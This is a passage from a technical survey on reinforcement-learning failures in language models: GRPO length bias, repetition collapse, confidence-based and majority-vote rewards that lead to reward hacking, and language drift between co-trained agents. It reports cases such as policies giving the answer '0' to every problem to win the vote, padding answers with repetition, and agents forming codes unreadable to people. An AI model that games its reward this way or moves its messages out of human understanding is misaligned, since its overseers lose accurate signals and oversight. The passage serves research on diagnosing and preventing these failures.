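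Responses can also grow when the reward has no length bias. Under the averaged GRPO loss, a wrong response of 2,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a 200-token one gets. Training therefore suppresses short wrong answers faster than long ones, and the remaining wrong answers get longer. The averaging also favors short correct answers, so the overall trend in length depends partly on how often the policy is right.

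Dividing by a constant instead of the response's own length removes this effect. Cheng and colleagues divided by the maximum length in their baseline. *DAPO* averages over all the tokens in a batch, which gives every token the same weight, so a long bad response counts for more than a short one.

Repetition can take over much faster than either of these biases. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with minimum step scores and partial exact checks, but doubled the step scores. Training was stable up to step 360, and wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than correct ones. At step 361, responses that were highly repetitive or had reached the length limit were marked correct for the first time. By step 365, reward and accuracy had dropped sharply. The collapse took about five updates, one per step.

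Cheng and colleagues blame the repetitive responses marked correct, because each one reinforced the repetition along with the right answer. The exact check accepted them because it did not assess anything except the answer, and the step scorer had not seen such text in training. The timing supports this explanation, but their attempt to test it was inconclusive. They gave repetitive responses a reward of 0, using a detector that looked for repeated strings, and training still collapsed. According to them, the policy switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms, which the detector missed. (Rewards based on the policy's own confidence can also favor repetition, without any outside scorer.)

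### Reading reward, accuracy and length together

Responses can become shorter or longer whether or not the scorer is at fault, so, again, finding the cause requires checking reward and accuracy as well as length.

| Run | Training reward | Accuracy | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-trained policy, Zhao and colleagues | judge accepts about 90% | no real answers | under 30 tokens |
| Minimum step scores after step 270, Cheng and colleagues | rises | falls | empty or irrelevant |
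| Verdict without format rules, Rahman and colleagues | reaches 1.0 | near zero | extra solved problem added |
| Doubled step scores after step 361, Cheng and colleagues | falls | falls | repeat up to the limit |
| Collapsed runs with a length bonus, *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* | probably falls | falls to 60–66% | 591 to 1,453 tokens |

The first three runs show reward hacking. In the last two, reward and accuracy fell together, which suggests a problem with the optimizer, although a flaw in the reward may have started the decline. In the repetitive run, for example, the step scorer did not discourage repetition.

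When the reward has several parts, plotting only the total can make it look as if the policy is fooling the scorer, even though every part is accurate. This happens when a length bonus rises faster than correctness falls, so the total goes up. Plotting each part separately avoids this mistake. Measured accuracy can also mislead, because a response cut off at the length limit counts as wrong even if the policy was about to answer. Testing the same policy with a higher limit shows how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the cutoff.

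Shorter responses with steady accuracy may be what the developers wanted. In the zero-penalty run that did not collapse, responses had shrunk by more than half at step 1,000, while accuracy was 87.8 percent, one point below its starting value. The other zero-penalty run had the same accuracy at step 400, when its responses were already half their original length, but it had lost seven points by step 600.

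When responses become very short, one can also test the scorer directly by submitting a single response from the collapsed policy as the answer to a hundred unrelated questions. No text can be right for all of them, so a high pass rate means the scorer is at fault.

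## Rewards taken from the model's own confidence

Some training methods compute the reward from the policy's confidence in its own output instead of using an outside scorer, so developers can train on problems without known answers. Accuracy often improves at first. With longer training on many problems, the policy grows more confident while its accuracy falls, and it may end up giving the same answer to every problem.

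### Five measures of confidence

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of such rewards, testing five in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* In the table, $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $\pi_t$ is the policy's next-token distribution at that position, and $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

| Reward | Formula |
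|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the response gives the most frequent answer in its group, otherwise 0 |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\Vert\, \pi_t)$ |
| Negative token entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log \pi_t(y_t)$ |
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t \pi_t(y_t)$ |

Suppose eight responses to a problem end in 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 7, 9 and 30. Under majority vote, the three that end in 12 earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, whether or not 12 is correct.

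Self-certainty measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform. With a vocabulary of four tokens, it is 0 if all four are equally likely and about 2.1 if one has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Token entropy also uses the whole distribution, while average log-probability uses only the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

### The sharpening argument

He et al. argue that all five rewards sharpen the starting model, concentrating its probability on responses it already preferred. Their theorem covers majority vote, where the most frequent answer earns 1 and every other answer earns 0. The KL-penalized optimum derived earlier therefore multiplies the odds of the most frequent answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, raising its probability from $p$ to $p^*$.

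A training step moves $p$ part of the way to $p^*$. The next step starts from the updated policy and uses it as the reference for the KL penalty. With $\beta = 1$ and full steps, an answer's probability rises from 30 percent to 54, 76 and then 90 percent. If the reference were always the original model, the probability would stop at 54 percent. The choice of reference hardly matters in practice, because most of these runs used no KL penalty.

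Under the theorem, $p$ tends to 1 and all other answers disappear if the most frequent answer never changes and $p$ rises at every step. The second condition is too weak as stated, since a rising sequence can level off below 1. The proof uses a stronger condition, that each step covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to $p^*$.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained separately on each of four mathematics problems, with 1,024 responses per step. The leading answer to each problem never changed, and its probability rose from 7–15 percent to at least 98.5 percent in 50 steps.

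Ordinary training uses far fewer responses, often eight, and a close competitor can then win the vote. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often this happens. If each answer has its own logit and two answers lead by a clear margin over the rest, the runner-up wins with probability of approximately

$$P\!\left(Z > \frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right),$$

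where $Z$ is a standard normal variable, $\zeta_0$ is the initial gap between the two logits, $\eta$ is the effective step size and $\bar\sigma$ measures the noise in the votes. In one simulated example with groups of eight, the runner-up won 30 percent of the runs. A few early votes settle the matter. When Hwang and colleagues trained language models on multiple-choice questions, no answer that had reached 95 percent lost its lead afterwards, in 1,792 cases. So majority-vote training sharpens toward an early favorite, which is usually but not always the model's initial one.

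For the other rewards, He and colleagues offer only a proof sketch, which assumes that a more probable response always earns a higher reward. This is true of sequence probability, but it can fail for the averaged rewards when responses differ in length. A response of ten tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a total probability of about 0.001 and an average log-probability of −0.69. A response of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a lower total probability, about 0.00003, but a higher average log-probability, −0.11. Self-certainty needs a separate argument, because the model's next-token distributions can be sharply peaked even when the response is improbable.

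### Early gains and later collapse

In the main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They sampled eight responses per problem and used no KL penalty or entropy bonus. They tested the policy on problems from the AIME and AMC competitions and, for comparison, ran an experiment with rewards based on known answers.

Training on majority-vote rewards at first matched or exceeded training on known answers. Accuracy then fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising, a clear case of reward hacking.

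He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of responses per problem. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, though at very different times. With 64 problems per batch, majority-vote training collapsed within 20 steps if each update used a mini-batch of one, because the later updates relied on votes from an outdated policy. More responses per problem make the vote more reliable but also led to earlier collapse. Runs with 32 responses collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the full pass through the data.

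A KL penalty of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. He and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the reward and the penalty. A simpler explanation is that a penalty this weak barely restrains the policy, since the optimal policy still multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by $e^{200}$.

Majority-vote training still collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data, even with the most stable combination of settings. He et al. conclude that the pattern is a fundamental limit of such rewards. The evidence supports this for the models and settings they tried, but a search over four settings cannot rule out a stable recipe.

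### How each formula fails

The rewards differ in what the policy can do to raise them, and the failures follow from the formulas.

**Sequence probability and short answers.** When the reward is the probability of the whole response, every extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. A 10-token response with probability 0.95 per token scores 0.60, while a 500-token response with probability 0.99 per token scores 0.007, even though the policy is more confident in each token. GRPO's normalization strengthens the bias toward short responses, because one short response among seven long ones gets close to the largest possible advantage. As expected, the policy's responses became too brief. Outside scorers also led to brevity, but because they accepted empty text.

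**Averaged entropy and repetition.** Averaging log-probability over tokens removes the penalty for extra tokens and creates an incentive to add predictable ones. If 200 tokens of reasoning have an average log-probability of −0.30, adding 200 repeated tokens at −0.01 improves the average to −0.155, and adding 800 improves it to −0.068. Average token entropy has the same weakness, because the next word is easy to predict once the text repeats. He et al. suggest average log-probability as a likely remedy for the brevity problem, but both rewards led to repetitive padding.

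**Self-certainty and slow decline.** Self-certainty also averages over tokens, so its formula does not rule out padding. In practice, it declined slowly and didn't collapse within one pass. It was unusually insensitive to the number of responses and the mini-batch size, but its gains were smaller.

A majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer, so the policy gains nothing by padding or shortening its reasoning. It can still earn full reward by giving the same answer to every problem. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, warned that a policy could exploit a vote by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports this behavior in Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps on science questions. For a problem about a sugar solution, the policy correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final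 answer. All the other responses also gave 0, so the reward was 1.

GRPO adds to the pressure for agreement. *JURY-RL* (2026) notes that as the majority grows, the advantage of each agreeing response shrinks toward zero and the penalty on each dissenting response grows. In a group of eight with one dissenting response, the advantages are 0.38 and −2.65. The total size of the advantages still falls as the majority grows, because it is largest when the group is evenly split. Dissenting answers are usually less likely, so penalizing them lowers entropy, in line with the covariance account.

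### Why wrong votes can still help

He et al. also trained on 25 problems one at a time, using average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only made the policy more confident in the answer it already gave, whether right or wrong. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. The result depended mostly on whether the highest-scoring response in each group tended to be correct.

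Training can also change which answer is in the majority. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Before training, a majority vote over 1,024 responses was right on 50.8 percent of the problems. A policy that always gave those majority answers would be equally accurate, but after training, single responses were right 68.1 percent of the time. The difference is about five problems, so the majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on several problems, contrary to the theorem's first assumption.

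Something learned on one problem must therefore carry over to others. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain how in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. All problems in a batch update the same weights, and at ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in its output. A wrong vote matters only if it pushes in the same direction as other wrong votes. If the errors are unrelated, their sum grows with the square root of the number of problems, while the useful signal grows in proportion to that number.

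They compared the gradients from votes with the gradients from known answers, using the same responses from five models. After correcting for sampling noise, they found that the cosine between the two gradients was 1 within the margin of error for every model. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, yet the full update raised the expected true reward on 82 percent of them.

The errors don't cancel if they follow a common rule. Reversing 30 percent of the correct labels at random didn't change the direction of the update, but reversing the same share according to response length did. Wilson and colleagues also found that training on known answers still performed better. Their account explains the early gains well, but not the later collapse, when the votes do share an error.

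### Few problems are safer than many

Collapse depends strongly on the number of training problems. He et al. trained on sets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems, for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training stayed stable with 128 or fewer problems and led to reward hacking with 512 or more. The results were the same across three random seeds for each of the sizes 32, 128 and 512.

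He et al. chose 32 problems on which the starting model's majority answer was almost always wrong, then trained the model with majority votes as the reward. The model became confident in these wrong answers, but its accuracy on AIME and AMC problems improved.

They argue that this happens because training on a small set of problems changes the policy only locally, while training on a large set shifts its behavior in general. As evidence, they report a KL divergence of 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems and about twice that on 512. Both values are small, and the comparison does not show why the larger shift should be harmful.

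The sizes also differ in how often each problem appears during training. In 600 steps, each problem appears 600 times in a set of 32, about 38 times in a set of 512 and about once in a set of 16,384. This difference is central to the theory that follows.

### A bias shared by all problems

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the dataset-size effect by two competing processes. Repeated visits to a problem make the policy settle on a separate answer for that problem, while a bias toward one particular answer can grow through the weights that all problems share. With more problems, each takes longer to settle, so the shared bias has more time to grow.

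In the simplest version, every problem has two possible answers, plus and minus. The policy gives plus with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a logit. Each vote uses three responses. A sampled plus wins unless both other responses are minus, so it earns an average reward of $1-(1-p)^2$, and a sampled minus earns $1-p^2$. Weighting the corresponding changes to the logit by these rewards gives the average update

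$$F(z) = p(1-p)\big[p^2-(1-p)^2\big] = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

It is positive when plus is the likelier answer and negative when minus is. Left alone, each problem therefore moves toward its current favorite.

Now let $N$ problems share a parameter $v$, so that problem $i$ has the logit $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$. The part $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the coupling. On average, only a fraction $1/N$ of the training signal reaches any given $u_i$, but all of it reaches $v$. With learning rate $\eta$, the average motion is

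$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all problems.

Suppose that half the problems start at $+a$ and half at $-a$. The average $\langle F\rangle$ is then zero, and there is no common push. If chance shifts every logit by a small amount $w$, the average becomes

$$\tfrac12\big[F(a+w)+F(-a+w)\big] \approx F'(a)\,w.$$

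The shift grows if the slope $F'(a)$ is positive, which is true when $a$ is below $\ln(2+\sqrt3) \approx 1.32$. At $a = 1.32$, the policy gives its preferred answer 79 percent of the time. Training therefore amplifies a shared bias on problems where the policy is less confident than this and damps it on problems where the policy is more confident.

While the shift grows at rate $\eta\lambda^2F'(a)$, the confidence $a$ rises at rate $\eta F(a)/N$. Dividing one by the other eliminates time:

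$$\frac{d\ln w}{da} = \lambda^2 N\,\frac{F'(a)}{F(a)}.$$

Integrating from the initial confidence to 1.32 gives the total growth of $\ln w$,

$$\Lambda = \lambda^2 N \ln\frac{F^*}{F(a)},$$

where $F^*$ is the value of $F$ at 1.32, about 0.096. Collapse occurs when $\Lambda$ is large enough for the initial random shift to overturn the problems on the losing side. In Ding's simulations this happened at about $\Lambda_c = 2.6$, a growth factor of 13. The critical number of problems is therefore

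$$N_c \approx \frac{\Lambda_c}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)]}.$$

An initial confidence of 0.5, expressed as a logit, corresponds to a probability of 0.62 for the preferred answer. Then $F(0.5)$ is 0.0576, and the log-ratio is $\ln(0.0962/0.0576)$, or 0.51. With an illustrative coupling of 0.1, $N_c$ is $2.6/(0.01 \times 0.51)$, about 510. A direct simulation gave 536. According to the formula, 128 problems multiply the initial shift by less than 2, 512 multiply it by 14, and 2,048 could multiply it by tens of thousands.

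The result is close to the range where He and colleagues saw collapse begin, but this is not evidence for the theory, because nobody has measured the coupling in their model and $N_c$ is very sensitive to it. $N_c$ would be about 2,000 with a coupling of 0.05 and about 130 with a coupling of 0.2.

The effect of the starting model's confidence is better evidence for the theory, though only qualitative. A less confident model should collapse more easily. He et al. found that Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200, while a version with further supervised training, which started with lower entropy, stayed stable throughout.

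The findings on group size agree less well. In Ding's simulations, the threshold was higher for larger groups (1,557 problems at 16 responses per problem), whereas in the experiments of He and colleagues, policies trained with larger groups collapsed sooner. The two results do not strictly conflict, since the simulations show whether a policy eventually collapses and the experiments show how soon.

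### A test in a small Transformer

Ding tested the mechanism in a real network, a two-layer Transformer. The task was to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding trained the network briefly with labels, then on majority votes alone. In collapsing runs, the reward approached 1 while accuracy fell from 82 percent to chance, because the network gave the same answer to every input.

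A modified version removed the shared direction by running the network on each input twice, once with the input's halves exchanged, and subtracting one output from the other. This cancels any bias common to all inputs. None of the 168 runs collapsed. When Ding put a shared bias back with a strong enough coupling, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is strong causal evidence that collapse onto a single answer needs a shared direction, at least in this network.

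The quantitative predictions did much worse. Before training, Ding measured how far a gradient step on one problem moves the logits of the others (the network's kernel), and used this to predict which runs would collapse. Across 154 combinations of network, settings and training-set size, the predictions matched the majority outcome in 71 percent of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73 percent. They ranked runs by risk fairly well but greatly underestimated that risk, with an average predicted chance of collapse of 46 percent against an observed rate of 71 percent. In one network for which the theory predicted essentially no growth of the shared bias, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. One reason for these errors is that the kernel can change greatly during training.

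Ding also tried adding an entropy bonus on the answers pooled across a batch, which rewards the policy for using both answers equally often overall without making it less certain on individual problems. With a weight of at least 0.5, the threshold from the theory, none of 24 runs ended with the same answer to every problem, but accuracy still fell to about chance. The network learned a confident, balanced rule unrelated to the sums, because other shared directions replaced the one the bonus had suppressed. A monitor that checks only whether answers vary across problems would not detect this failure.

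Ding did not test a pretrained language model. The theory gives a plausible reason why large sets are dangerous, but developers can't yet use it to work out how many problems are safe.

### Model Collapse Step

If better starting models take longer to collapse under self-rewarded training, the time to collapse can be used to measure how good a starting model is. He et al. call this measure the Model Collapse Step. They train with rewards based on majority votes and record the first step at which those rewards agree with rewards based on known answers on fewer than 1 percent of responses.

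For seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, they compared this number with how much each model improved on AIME 2024 when trained on known answers. Models that collapsed later improved more. The number predicted improvement better than a common alternative, the difference between a model's success rate in 256 attempts and in one. Measuring it for all seven models took an estimated 1.19 billion tokens, against 6.66 billion for full training.

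With settings chosen to speed up collapse, three models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195. Much of the correlation may therefore come from the gap between these two groups, and seven models are too few to show how well the measure ranks models within a group.

Finding the collapse step requires known answers, because He et al. define collapse by comparing votes with those answers. They nevertheless present the measure as free of known answers, since training uses only votes. Checking when the majority-vote reward rises to 1 might work as a substitute, but the reward would also reach 1 on a small set where the policy converges without collapsing.

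### Where these rewards are useful

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives two conditions under which entropy minimization can help. The model must already assign meaningful probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the target problems. Developers can estimate both from a small labelled sample before training.

The best-supported use of these rewards is training on the test problems themselves, without their answers. Test sets are usually small. On the 40 problems of AMC 2023, He and colleagues found that majority-vote rewards raised accuracy, which then levelled off without collapse. Accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved.

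Early gains on larger sets can also match those from known answers. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and got 67.8 percent on MATH-500 with a majority-vote reward, compared with 67.4 percent for GRPO with known answers. Their own reward, which favors responses whose intermediate steps consistently point to their final answer, reached 68.2 percent. But it compares that answer with the other answers in the group, so if every response gives the same answer, each step trivially supports it, and the reward alone does not rule out the universal-answer exploit.

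Majority votes are least reliable on the problems where the policy is least sure. For these, *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) has the model check the leading candidate answers and skip the problem if none passes. This check, combined with a bonus for varied response lengths on problems the model has mastered, raised single-attempt accuracy by an average of 9.8 percentage points over plain majority-vote training.

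Self-checking can also replace voting altogether. He et al. had Qwen3 models judge their own solutions to a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, and used those judgments as the reward. This worked much better than rewarding average log-probability. The judgments became less accurate around step 200, as the policy began to exploit them, but then recovered while true accuracy kept rising. It probably helped that checking a sum is far easier than finding one. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model still succeeded with only one of the two judging prompts. The instruction-tuned version succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60 percent to more than 80 percent.

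## Language drift in agents trained to communicate

Language drift can occur when two models learn together and one is the only reader of what the other writes. Researchers typically pretrain both on human language and then reward the pair only for success at a shared task. This is similar to training a model on its own confidence, where the model supplies its own reward. Task scores rise, but the messages may become unusable to anyone else. Most of the detailed experiments date from 2017 to 2021 and used small networks.

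### Why the reward leaves the language open

One model, the speaker, sees an observation $o$ and sends a message $m$. The other, the listener, reads $m$ and takes an action $a$. The pair's expected reward is

$$J = \sum_{o,m,a} p(o)\, S(m \mid o)\, L(a \mid m)\, R(o,a),$$

where $S$ and $L$ are the two policies. The reward $R$ depends on the observation and the action, but not on the message.

If the speaker replaces each message with another using a fixed one-to-one code, and the listener decodes the new messages with the same code, the sum contains the same terms as before, so $J$ does not change. With ten words for ten objects, there are about 3.6 million such codes, all with the same reward, and only one of them matches English.

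Pretraining teaches the speaker and listener English, but the task reward does nothing to keep them using it. If an update shifts how the speaker uses a word, the listener can adjust, and the new usage earns as much reward as the old one. This mutual adjustment is called co-adaptation. The pair can also drop anything the listener doesn't need, such as articles and English word order.

### The negotiation agents of 2017

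The best-known case comes from Facebook's AI laboratory, where Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017) trained agents to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own private values for the items, which added up to 10 points, and both scored zero if they reported different deals. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people, then practised against another agent for points.

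When the researchers updated both agents, the language diverged from English. In an example from a July 2017 magazine article quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes, one agent wrote "I can can I I everything else", and the other replied "Balls have zero to me" and kept repeating "to me". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said that nothing in the reward favored English. He compared the result to shorthand, in which saying "the" five times might mean that the speaker wants five copies of an item.

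The team stopped some experiments and changed the training. Later press reports claimed that alarmed researchers had shut the system down, but Lewis told Snopes that there was no panic and that the project continued. In the published method, the agent trains with a frozen copy of the imitation model as its partner and gets one supervised update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

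These changes kept the language close to English. Perplexity on human messages, which is lower when a model predicts them better, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues note that this rise may partly reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

A frozen listener prevents co-adaptation, but it is also a learned reward that the speaker can exploit. The trained agent beat the frozen partner 7.1 points to 4.2, but averaged only 4.3 points against people, below the imitation model's 4.7. People also walked away from more of its negotiations. The agents trained for reward tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the frozen partner than on people.

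### The translation game

The negotiation task has no correct wording against which to compare a message. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, designed a game that does:

1. Agent A reads a French image caption and writes an English sentence.
2. Agent B reads only the English sentence and tries to produce the German caption.
3. Agent A's reward is the log-probability that B gives to the correct German caption. Agent B learns from that caption by ordinary supervised training.

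Both agents start as competent translators. Training uses no human English, but the dataset includes an English version of every caption, so the researchers could use BLEU to measure how far A's sentences had drifted from that version. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a human one.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 27.18 | 16.30 |
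| Only B | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, plus image grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, plus language model (Wikipedia) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, plus language model (image captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Both, plus language model (Wikipedia) and grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Both, plus language model (image captions) and grounding | 26.24 | 27.86 |

With the task reward alone, the English score fell by more than half while the German score rose by eight points. Training B alone produced six of those eight points, and every constrained version translated into German better than the unconstrained one, so better translation did not require the drifted code.

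B could produce German sentences even when A's messages were ungrammatical and repetitive. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, A wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times. B still produced a German sentence about an older man in a black shirt. In one run, A wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 examples where the English reference had "child", although no training text linked the two words. Without a length limit, the messages grew very long through repetition, so the researchers capped them at the length of the French source.

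The language-model constraint adds a term to A's reward:

$$\log p_B(\text{German} \mid \text{English}) + \beta_{\text{LM}} \log p_{\text{LM}}(\text{English}).$$

The added term depends only on the English sentence, so a fluent sentence about the wrong thing scores as well as a fluent sentence about the right one. Image grounding instead adds a term that depends on the sentence's content, $\beta_G \log p_G(\text{image} \mid \text{English})$, where a pretrained model estimates how well the sentence identifies the captioned picture.

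The difference shows in which human words the agent reproduced. On text from the pretraining domain, the language-model term raised recall of "to" from 22 to 55 percent, but noun recall rose only from 38 to 39 percent and adjective recall fell from 32 to 21 percent. Adding grounding raised noun recall to 43 percent and brought adjective recall back to 33 percent. Grounding alone did little for the English score, presumably because a few content words in any order are enough to identify a picture.

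Training the language model on image captions instead of Wikipedia raised English BLEU by 3.4 points, more than grounding did. Grounding added 2.0 points to the Wikipedia version and 1.2 to the caption version. The language model also caused agents to overuse quotation marks, which are common in language-modeling text but rare in captions.

### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish three types of drift:

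- **Structural drift** is a loss of fluency and grammar. They measure it by the log-probability of the message under an outside language model, $\log p(m)$.
- **Semantic drift** is a loss of literal accuracy, as when "tree" comes to mean the ground. They measure it by the log-probability of the message given the image, $\log p(m \mid i)$, and by word overlap with human captions.
- **Pragmatic drift** is a gap between what the speaker's partner takes a message to mean and what a person takes it to mean. They estimate it by subtracting people's success rate from the partner's.

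In their game, a speaker sees two clip-art scenes and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. All the speakers below except the captioner learned together with a listener. The success rates are for pairs of similar scenes, and guessing gives 0.50.

| Speaker | Success with own listener | Success with people | $\log p(m)$ | $\log p(m \mid i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captioner, no task reward | 0.77 | 0.78 | −8.6 | −7.7 |
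| Task reward only, no pretraining | 0.98 | 0.50 | – | – |
| Captioner fine-tuned on reward | 0.82 | 0.62 | −442 | −280 |
| Same, with a KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.69 | −11.8 | −10.8 |
| Reward plus captioning loss, weight 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.71 | −18.1 | −19.7 |
| Reward plus captioning loss, weight 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | −10.7 | −10.6 |
| Frozen captioner with noisy-channel reranker | 0.83 | 0.86 | −10.0 | −8.6 |

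The speaker that did best with its own listener was useless to people. This counts as reward hacking only if the speaker was being trained to communicate with people.

Measuring the fluency of an agent's messages is a poor substitute for testing them on people. Raising the weight of the captioning loss from 0.1 to 1 made the messages far more probable as English, but people's success did not improve. The KL penalty removed most of the structural drift, but people still did worse than with the untrained captioner.

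The reranking method in the last row leaves the captioner's weights alone. The frozen captioner writes 20 candidate descriptions, and reinforcement learning trains only a small scorer that picks one. In the noisy-channel version, the scorer combines how likely the caption is for the target image with an estimate of how well the caption singles out the target from the other image:

$$\pi(s \mid \text{images}, \text{target}) \propto p(\text{target} \mid s, \text{images})\; p(s \mid \text{target image}).$$

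Picking one of 20 samples can make any sentence at most 20 times as likely as before, so the KL divergence from the captioner's sampling distribution cannot exceed ln 20, about 3.0 nats. But the scorer cannot pick a good description that the captioner never writes.

Reranking prevents ungrammatical text, but agents can still form a code through their choice of sentences. To test this, Lazaridou and colleagues restricted a different reranker to captions that people had written for the target image, so every message was fluent and true. As they let training change more of the two agents, success with the trained listener rose from 0.88 to 0.96, while success with human listeners fell from 0.92 to 0.88.

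In one case the speaker chose the caption "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. People had to guess, but the trained listener picked the correct scene. The pair had apparently given the caption a narrower meaning, perhaps a hat of a certain color. A choice among five true captions can carry up to 2.3 bits, more than the one bit needed to tell two scenes apart. The fall in human success is fairly small, but likelihood measures would miss this drift because people wrote all the captions.

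The researchers also trained speakers against a frozen listener that had learned from human captions. One reranker trained this way scored 0.86 with people, up from 0.81 when the listener was trained alongside it. But the speaker trained on reward plus a lightly weighted captioning loss scored 0.80 with the frozen listener and 0.68 with people. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which a fixed listener largely prevents drift in meaning but a speaker can still learn to exploit the listener's quirks.

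### How two commands swap meanings

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyzes a game small enough to solve exactly. The speaker sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue". The listener then presses the red or blue button. Red is correct for the triangle and blue for the square.

Let $\theta_S$ be the probability that the speaker sends the right command in English, and $\theta_L$ the probability that the listener obeys a command in its English sense. The pair succeeds with probability

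$$\theta_S\theta_L + (1-\theta_S)(1-\theta_L).$$

This equals 1 when both parameters are 1, which is English, and also when both are 0, in which case the two commands have swapped meanings. Under gradient ascent, $\theta_S$ changes at a rate proportional to $\theta_L - \tfrac12$, and $\theta_L$ at a rate proportional to $\theta_S - \tfrac12$. Adding the two gives, with a suitable unit of time,

$$\frac{d}{dt}(\theta_S + \theta_L - 1) = \theta_S + \theta_L - 1.$$

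If the sum of the two parameters starts below 1, it keeps falling until both reach 0. For example, a listener that obeys 70 percent of the time and a speaker that is right 20 percent of the time start with a success rate of 38 percent. A plot of the reward would look like ordinary learning as success rises to 100 percent, even though "push red" ends up always producing blue.

The remedy is to share one listener between two speakers with opposite tasks. In the second speaker's task, blue is right for the triangle. If both speakers start with the same habits, their initial effects on the listener cancel out. A listener that starts above one half then moves each speaker toward the English command for its own task, and the speakers reinforce the listener's English. Jacob and colleagues prove that the listener never drifts in this case, whatever the speakers' starting point.

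Swapped commands would still earn full reward in the two-task game, so multitask training changes the course of learning but not which codes are optimal. The theory also covers only some cases of drift. In the single-task game, a listener that starts above one half drifts only if the speaker starts out wrong more often than right, but the translators in the French–English–German game started out competent and still drifted.

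The researchers tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which a speaker picks from 500 human-written commands and a listener controls the army. The commands' meanings could drift even though their wording was fixed. After joint training, the listener sometimes built spearmen when told to build swordsmen. Spearmen were slightly stronger overall, so misreading the command helped win games.

A listener trained on one version of the game won 48.4 percent of matches when paired with an unfamiliar speaker that imitated people, and a listener trained on three versions won 60.7 percent. Part of that difference reflects stronger play, because the listener trained on three versions also won more often with its own speaker (76.5 against 65.7 percent). Inspecting the commands directly gives better evidence that drift was reduced. The probabilities of building a unit other than the one named, added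 across the unit types, fell from 2.98 with one version to 1.98 with three.

### Seeded iterated learning

Another remedy borrows from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, repeat the following cycle, starting from a pretrained speaker and listener called the students:

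1. Copy the students to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for a limited number of steps.
3. Have the teacher speaker write its preferred message for many inputs.
4. Train the student speaker briefly to imitate those messages.
5. Hold the student speaker fixed and train the student listener to understand it.

Training a student briefly to imitate a teacher that has begun to drift is meant to preserve English. The idea is that in a short imitation phase the student learns patterns that recur across many messages but not irregular ones. In most cycles, an outside language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

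In the translation game, unconstrained training raised the German BLEU score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its pretrained level. When the researchers stopped iterated learning and continued with ordinary joint training, English deteriorated immediately while the German score kept improving.

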